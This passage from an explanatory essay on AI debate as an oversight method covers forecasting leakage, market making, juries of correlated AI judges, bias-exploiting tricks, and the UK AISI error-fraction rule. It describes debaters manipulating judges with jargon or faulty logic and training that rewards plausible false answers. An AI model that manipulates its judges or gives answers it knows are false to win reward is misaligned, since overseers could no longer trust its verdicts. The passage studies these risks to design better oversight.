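2⁸ × (1/3)² = 256/9 ≈ 28.

| Towns with an outbreak | Likelihood ratio for Alice | Judge's belief in Alice's answer, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 9 | 171 | 90% |
| 8 | 28 | 60% |
| 7 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4% |

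Ten observations can therefore make a judge take a surprising answer seriously, but they can't do much more unless nearly all of them support the same answer. The calculation also assumes that the towns are independent. If one flood carried the disease to all ten, the records are much weaker evidence.

The records must also be new to the debaters, which is hard to ensure when the debaters are language models trained on much of the internet. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model can depend on recognising a case. A language model had to identify which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as relativity against the ether, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, when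 the researchers renamed everything.

Memory doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model also did well on the made-up cases until the names were changed. Even after the renaming, the model identified relativity every time, apparently from the form of its equation. A judge who wants hidden data should prefer unpublished records to disguised published ones.

### Questions about events after the cutoff

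Researchers often ask a language model to forecast events that happened after its training cutoff, whose outcomes it should not have seen. This is called backtesting, and it lets them score the forecasts immediately. The difficulty is leakage, which occurs when information about an outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe three ways this happens:

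- The choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the researcher already has the answer can work out that it is no.
- Search engines don't reliably exclude later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.
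- Cutoff dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November, once a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It may have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned after the chosen day fails because models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from before that day.

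Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions decided after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the older of these questions, as if they had seen the answers. A model's legitimate knowledge of the period just before its cutoff helps it more with events soon afterwards than with later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage or from skill.

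They also measured how much a leak improves forecasts. They trained two copies of a model on documents about 988 forecasting questions, and only one copy's documents included the outcomes. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). With 64 documents per question, the leak improved the score by 0.063 on average, by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions, and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore distorts a test most when the outcome is surprising, which is when a debate judge most needs the test.

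Even a partial leak does a lot of damage. Suppose it moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original error, so the Brier score falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. The next table applies this to the ten towns. Alice still forecasts 0.8 for each town, while Bob's forecasts start at 0.4 and move towards what the records show.

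| How far the leak moves Bob's forecasts | Bob's forecast for a town with an outbreak | Bob's forecast for a town without one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 28 to 1 for Alice |
| 30% of the way | 0.58 | 0.28 | Even |
| 50% of the way | 0.70 | 0.20 | 5.5 to 1 for Bob |
| All the way | 1 | 0 | 149 to 1 for Bob |

Even a vague memory of which towns were affected is enough for Bob's false theory to win. A judge should therefore ask how each forecast follows from the debater's theory. If Bob blames something unrelated to the river, he should have to explain why he expects outbreaks in some of these towns and not in others.

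Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests are usable if researchers have an uncontaminated comparison, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with forecasts that earlier models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage over the earlier models fell by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in several other leading models at the cutoffs tested, though their tests could have missed small leaks.

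### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The surest protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, does this. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, says the approach removes the risk that a model has trained on the answers. The first rankings come after about ten days, so the method is fast enough for occasional audits of debaters, though too slow for most training.

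AI systems have become good at such questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with an old human result.

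*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also found a small gap, in a contest that used current human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

These scores are a less certain guide to how well AI systems would do on questions most people get wrong. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Most forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's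 own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

If a judge gives both debaters the accepted view, either can earn a respectable score by repeating it. The judge should therefore measure how much each debater's forecasts improve on that view. The questions also have to be independent of one another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could guess who will win an election, base every other political forecast on that guess, and appear very skilled half the time.

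### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to hide the answer is to train a model only on texts written before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model trained on English texts from before 1931. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. To test debate, researchers could have two such models argue about a dispute that scientists settled after the cutoff date, and see whether the judge picks the right side.

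Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Despite filtering, Levine and colleagues' model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues can give the wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces one leak in its model, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a publication series that began before 1913. The catalogue listed later volumes under the year the series started, so they got through the filter.

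Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about historical events and counted how often the answers included correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on texts up to 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Trained on texts up to 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The leaks are rare, but they may be more common for the disputes that researchers would choose, because a modern editor is more likely to add a note about a famous discovery than about a minor event. Before using a model this way, researchers should ask it directly about the later discovery in several different wordings. These models also know little about their own period, so a poor debate between them might only show that they are weak debaters.

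### Predicting something that happens sooner

If a question will take decades to settle, the debaters can use a proxy, a related prediction that the judge can check soon. Two people who disagree about whether a drug prolongs life might predict what it does to patients' hearts within a month. Both have to accept the proxy beforehand, but it may still be a poor guide to the original question.

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, split almost equally between drug and placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 taking the placebo. A debater who thought the drugs saved lives would have been right in every short-term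 prediction about heartbeats, despite being wrong about survival.

Suppose ten observations give a likelihood ratio of 28 for Alice's claim about a proxy, but the proxy agrees with the true answer to the main question only 70% of the time. The ratio for the main question is then

(0.7 × 28 + 0.3)/(0.3 × 28 + 0.7) ≈ 2.2.

A judge who started at 5% should end at 10% instead of 60%. More observations of the same proxy would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The judge would do better to find a second proxy that could fail for a different reason, or to check how often the first was right in older cases with known long-term outcomes.

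### Predicting the judge instead of the world

A prediction market gives a forecast immediately, but someone eventually has to establish the answer to pay the winners. They can do this for only a random sample of the questions. A person running 1,000 debates could have debaters bet on the result of an expensive test in each, then choose 20 debates at random, run those tests and cancel the other bets. The debaters would still have a reason to forecast honestly in all 1,000, because they wouldn't know which ones would be tested.

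*AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, avoids the test altogether. One AI model predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the process, and a second, the adversary, tries to upset that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. The model states the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary presents an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible in either direction.
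3. The model updates its prediction, and the adversary's reward is the size of the change.
4. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge gives a final opinion, and the model's reward depends on how close each of its predictions came to it.

Suppose the model first predicts 10%. The adversary's argument raises this to 60%, which earns the adversary a reward of 0.5, and a counterargument then lowers it to 25%. If further arguments have no effect, the model learns to predict 25% from the start. The user can then discard the adversary and use the model to predict what the judge would think after hearing everything relevant. The adversary must maximize only its next reward, because otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces.

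*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that, with optimal play, market making can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, the class that ordinary debate reaches, and is probably larger. The proof needs a judge who accepts only arguments of a fixed, checkable form and can ask the model about smaller questions. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal objects that without such help, the model only predicts what a person would think after reading a limited number of arguments. A debate of the same length can represent a much larger tree of arguments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

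But the model earns its reward by correctly predicting what the judge will believe. Hubinger concedes that the process may settle on a false answer if false arguments convince people more than true ones. A market maker trained on a judge in 1600 might have confidently predicted that the judge would still believe, after hearing every argument, that the Earth stands still. That prediction could have been accurate, and Gassendi's experiment with falling stones would have affected the model's score only if someone had shown it to the judge.

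## Changing who judges

If no argument can free a judge from a false belief, someone else can judge. The physicist Max Planck thought new truths in science win in much this way. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth triumphs "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. He was recalling the 1890s, when he had argued with Wilhelm Ostwald and others about the nature of heat without persuading them. Ostwald doesn't fit the remark well, since he accepted atoms at 55 and lived for another 23 years.

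### Age and the acceptance of Darwin

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists had been slower to accept evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. According to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, the written opinions of 78 scientists in the ten years after publication showed no influence of age. In other accounts of the study, age was a minor factor. Either way, age was a poor guide to which side a scientist would take. The journal also cites a study of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, in which older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

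Hull, Tessner and Diamond could not study scientists who never put their views in writing. They looked at the claim that species evolve, which most biologists accepted fairly quickly. Most biologists did not accept natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species evolve, until about the 1930s, long after the scientists of 1859 had died. Planck's remark fits the acceptance of natural selection better, although by then biologists also had genetics to support it.

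### After a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied ordinary research instead of revolutions. The researchers started with 12,935 leading American life scientists and identified the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each article that one of the 452 had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected other articles with similar content. Each collection counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar articles by leading scientists who were still alive.

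Activity in the two groups of subfields followed similar paths until the deaths and then diverged, so the deaths probably caused the divergence. The stars' former collaborators published less in the affected subfields afterwards. Everyone else published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues. Much of the extra work came from scientists new to the subfield, and an unusually large share of it became highly cited.

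Fewer than 1% of the stars had sat on the panels that review grant applications, so most had not been blocking rivals' funding that way. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. But after a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to grants or journals.

This is good evidence that a prominent person can keep other people's ideas out of a field, but weaker evidence for Planck's remark, because article and citation counts don't show that the newcomers were right or that the star had been wrong. The 8.6% increase is also modest. The researchers warn against applying the result to sciences with very small or very large teams, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

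A judge whose views everyone knows could affect a debate the way a star scientist affects a subfield. Debaters learn which arguments lose in front of that judge and stop making them. Changing the judge from time to time, without revealing who comes next, would give them a reason to try those arguments again.

### What a new judge changes

A new generation starts with different beliefs, but these are not necessarily truer. Students who learned biology in the Soviet Union around 1950, for example, were taught Lysenko's false doctrine. An experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of a surprising answer raises a sceptical judge's belief in it from 5% to 50%, and a newcomer's from 50% to 95%. The newcomer therefore accepts the answer sooner, whether it is true or the experiment was misleading.

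A person running a debate can't wait for a new generation of judges. The nearest substitutes are a fresh judge, several judges chosen because they disagree, and a jury.

A fresh judge hasn't yet formed a view of the case, but people form one quickly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its claims, but this made no overall difference. The experiment didn't include debate, which might have helped more. A sensible precaution is to show a judge the two competing answers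 without revealing which one the AI system prefers.

Starting a new conversation is an easy way to get an AI judge with no memory of the last debate. But every copy of a model has the same training and therefore much the same starting beliefs. For example, new copies of a judge with the physics of 1600 would all expect a stone dropped from a tower to land behind it if the Earth moved.

The person running a debate can test whether it sways judges who start out disagreeing by presenting the same arguments to a believer and a sceptic. If both move towards the same answer, something in the arguments outweighed their different starting points, but if each moves further towards their own side, the verdict depends mainly on which of them judges.

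### Believers and sceptics

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran such a comparison on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges first said whether a claim was true. They then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

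| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate moved both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points towards the truth. Its advantage over consultancy was clear among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it could be due to chance. Part of the advantage came from the harm that consultants did. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept it only 49% of the time.

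The sceptics were already right about 62% of the claims before hearing anything, nearly as often as the mainstream judges. Their general beliefs had not misled them about most of these claims, so the experiment is weaker evidence about truths that a judge finds absurd. Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with AI judges. On COVID-19, AI judges instructed to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such roles. The models' training data may have included the same claims.

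Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges in each part of the experiment started with a false belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also think that American policy towards them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

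One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true claim and another for the false one, each in three statements of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is too large to put down to chance, but the comparison with consultancy is less secure. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. In another part of the experiment, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, which chance could also explain.

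AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to add. Debate helped AI judges much more in earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the debaters could quote a story the judge hadn't read.

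Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved like the stubborn judges in the test described above. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results don't cleanly measure open-mindedness, because the instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind for a strong enough reason. A model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

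### Eleven votes

A jury adds up the opinions of several judges. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how much a majority vote gains from this. If eleven judges decide independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that most of them are right is

Σ C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of eleven. The table gives the result for this and other sizes of jury.

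| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A jury exaggerates whatever tendency its members have. Where most people believe something false, adding members makes the right verdict less likely.

Average accuracy on a mixed set of questions can hide this. Suppose the true answer sounds wrong on one question in five, and judges are right 20% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 60%. With a jury of eleven, overall accuracy rises to 74%, but accuracy on the questions whose true answers sound wrong drops from 20% to about 1%.

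So a jury is useful only once its typical member is more likely to be right than wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debate made this true. If every judge had the average chance of being right on every question and the judges decided independently, a jury of eleven would have been right 28% of the time before the debate and 70% after it.

### Jurors who make the same mistakes

Hundreds of AI judges can be assembled at little cost, but they are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used ten small open models as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth only 3.5 independent judges.

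Stronger judges shared even more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the formula for correlated evidence, the three count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges.

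Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Across six strong models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between strong and weak models was only 0.07. The six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weak ones raised that to 3.8. Yet the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strongest models on their own, at 93.3%. The weaker judges made different mistakes, but also many more. On a second set of questions, where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

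Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. One small model was right 46.3% of the time when it answered once and 48.2% when the majority of five answers was used.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of mathematical, scientific and general questions. Majority votes among the best models gained only 0.06 percentage points. When the models criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own, accuracy fell in every arrangement tested.

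*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by one AI judge and found that a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. This is the most worrying figure for a debate over a surprising truth, because if models share a misconception, a vote among them will only confirm it. The study's juries of three or four models also never clearly beat their best member.

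### Voting and talking

People's errors vary more, so a jury helps more when its members are human. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate to calculate how small groups would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the experiment with people.

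Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. The individual judges whose answers went into these votes were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so a simple majority added perhaps a percentage point and weighting by confidence added another three. Weighting helped because confident judges were right more often. Of those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Weighting would do harm if a debater could make judges confident in a false answer.

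Letting people discuss the case before answering again did not clearly improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. People who discussed the case with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that gain could be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges was sometimes harmful. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three or seven judges and gave a majority of one to either the true or the false belief. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed models from three companies. The researchers counted how often a judge in the minority changed sides during the discussion.

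| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the true answer | Minority judges who gave up the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct ones had been more confident before the discussion. In mixed panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often. This difference between uniform and mixed panels is statistically significant only in panels of seven judges. Requiring uniform panels of three to reach agreement lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

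It isn't clear what made the mixed panels better, because their members had different invented backgrounds as well as different models, and the researchers did not vary the two separately. Even so, a person using AI judges has little reason to let copies of one model confer. It is safer to collect each judge's verdict separately and count the votes.

### Tricks that work on most jurors

A jury also offers little protection against a debater who exploits a weakness that most people share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how four such tricks affected people judging debates about its detective stories. Depending on the debate, one side exploited the tendency to stick to the first thing one hears, or used faulty logic, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. For each trick, the side using it sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent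 suspect. The four stories produced 68 debates, including one plain version for each story.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single trick.

Suppose each juror has a 55% chance of choosing the right side, and the dishonest debater's tricks lower this by 8.6 points to 46.4%. If eleven jurors vote independently and the majority decides, the chance of a correct verdict falls from 63% to 40%. The jury loses 23 points, compared with about 9 for a single juror, because the tricks make every juror more likely to choose the wrong side.

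Two features of the experiment probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only speeches that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, though training would select for persuasive speeches in a similar way. More importantly, the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not a debater used a trick. An honest opponent could normally point out that the jargon was empty or that a conclusion didn't follow, but the people in this study never heard such a reply.

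### Letting a debater overturn the judge

Another way to handle mistakes that judges share is to let a debater overrule them. The error-fraction proposal from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Geoffrey Irving set out in May 2025, does this. Bob, who argues that Alice's claim is false, may replace the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to the small fraction ε that people might get wrong. Alice wins only if her claim still holds.

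With 10,000 patient files and an ε of 1%, Bob may overturn the expert's answer on up to 100 files. One overturned answer is enough to defeat a claim that needs the support of every file, but 100 are far too few to defeat a claim that needs a majority and has the support of two-thirds. If the expert is wrong about at most 100 files, one of Bob's possible sets of changes corrects every error, so a claim that survives all of them must be true.

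The rule protects a judge from accepting a popular falsehood, but it doesn't help a surprising truth win. If Alice had told the judge of 1600 that the Earth stands still, her case would have rested on the judge's belief that a turning Earth would leave a falling stone behind. Bob could have overturned that answer, and she would have lost. But if she had argued that the Earth turns, the same judge would have rejected her account of the stone, and the rule doesn't let her overturn any answer. Neither claim would have survived, so the question would have stayed open, which is better than the judge confidently accepting a false answer.

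In practice, Bob can't write out the set, because it may cover an enormous number of questions. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate begins and call it Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, so it can't adapt its choices as the debate goes on. The judge also tries Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. Irving points out that Cliff would have to work out its whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

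In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without trusted answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It shows how much protection developers can have while the system remains useful, but the judges may be wrong more often than that protection covers.

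Dai's other objection is more fundamental. Suppose the question is whether a particular program will ever stop running, and the judge can answer any question of this kind. The answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overturn every answer that bears on this one. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge. Irving's reply did not address this objection. A dispute over a surprising truth has the same structure if it depends on a few unusual questions, as the argument about the tower did.

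Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and those mistakes are fairly random, whereas a manipulated person makes predictable mistakes in the direction the manipulator wants. The detective-story experiment supports Dearnaley, because its tricks moved verdicts towards whichever side used them. Manipulated judges could be wrong more often than ε allows, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Anyone who sets ε should therefore measure people's mistakes while a capable debater is trying to cause them.

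## When no available test can settle the question

Around 1600, astronomers knew of a test for whether the Earth circles the Sun, but nobody could measure precisely enough to carry it out. If the Earth moves to the other side of the Sun in six months, nearby stars should seem to shift against more distant ones. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the time, saw no shift. Followers of Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it, which was true but sounded like an excuse. Friedrich Bessel made the first convincing measurement of the shift in 1838. The star he measured, 61 Cygni, appears to move back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds, roughly a hundredth of the smallest shift Brahe could detect.

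A judge who heard this argument in 1600 should have answered that nobody could tell yet. An AI debate needs a way to reach that answer without letting every losing debater use it to avoid defeat.

### Arguing that nobody can tell

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater may say that a question is too hard to answer, but must then persuade the judge that not knowing is justified. In their example of a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali. Alice could respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it, and Bob could defeat her only if she had no such response.

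They also give an example from games. Suppose the question is who wins a board game with best play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate can settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her plea of ignorance. The judge only has to know the rules and count the moves.

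Alice has to show that good players can't avoid long games, not just that such games exist. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves. Likewise, listing ten remaining doubts about a claim doesn't show that any of them could change the answer.

For a question about the world, Alice could argue that no available observation distinguishes between the two answers. Bob would win by naming one that does, if the judge can check it.

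If a debater can always win by saying that nothing is certain, debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance about almost everything, but might not notice if she answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out. Developers could look for both failures by taking a question that a document answers and deleting the deciding passage from every copy. Good debaters should admit ignorance about the shortened document but not about the full one.

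### How confident a judge should be

Suppose a right verdict earns the judge 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 points and no verdict scores 0. If the judge's preferred answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average score from deciding is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%, so the judge should leave the question open below that. With a penalty of *L* points, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*).

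| Penalty for a wrong verdict | Decide only above | Average score from deciding at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 19 | 95% | −3.0 |

When a question has two possible answers, at least one of them has a probability of 50% or more. Leaving the question open can therefore be better than choosing the more probable answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1.

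Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same kind of scoring for tests of language models. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), and the instructions should state the threshold so that the model knows when to answer. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

The threshold does not protect a surprising truth from a judge with strong beliefs. A judge who gives the surprising answer a 5% chance gives the ordinary one 95%, which is above a threshold of 75% or even 90% before the debate starts. The same judge would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57 to reach 75% for the surprising answer. The person running the debate should therefore also require the evidence shown during the debate to favour the winning answer by some minimum ratio, such as 3. A judge in 1600 who had no idea how far away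 the stars were would have found Brahe's result almost as likely on either account, and so would have left the question open.

### When stated confidence is wrong

These thresholds work only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges shows what happens when judges are poorly calibrated. The last column of the table applies the penalty of 3 to their results.

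| Verdicts counted, by stated confidence after the debate | Share that were right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.3% | −0.55 |
| 75 or more out of 100 | 74.0% | −0.04 |
| 85 or more out of 100 | 75.0% | 0.00 |

Judges who decided only when their confidence was at least 85 would have left 72% of the cases open and still gained nothing on average. Their stated confidence was too high. The person running the debate can correct for this by testing judges on questions with known answers and replacing each stated confidence with the share of verdicts at that level that were right. Consultancy, in which people hear a single adviser, made the problem worse by raising their confidence without making them more accurate.

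AI systems often give no sign of doubt, even when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 in favour of an error. Some of the questions left out what or whom they were about, and only 27 of 471 attempts to answer these mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it. The study measured hedges that models offered unprompted, so asking for a probability may work better.

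### Why a forced verdict does more harm in training

A judge who has to decide without good evidence will usually choose the more plausible answer. In a single debate, this causes at most one mistake, which someone may later correct. In training, the verdict is also a reward that the debaters learn from.

Suppose that the plausible answer is true for 80% of a set of questions, and that the judge, lacking decisive evidence, chooses it 90% of the time. A debater who always gives the true answer, against an opponent who takes the other side, wins

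0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the time. A debater who always gives the plausible answer wins 90% of the time. Training therefore teaches debaters to give the plausible answer, even when they know it is false.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, so they worry only about systematic ones. A preference for the plausible answer is systematic. If the judge had to give a verdict, tossing a coin would do less harm, because neither answer would be rewarded more often. Leaving such debates out of training would be better still, though it would waste some computation.

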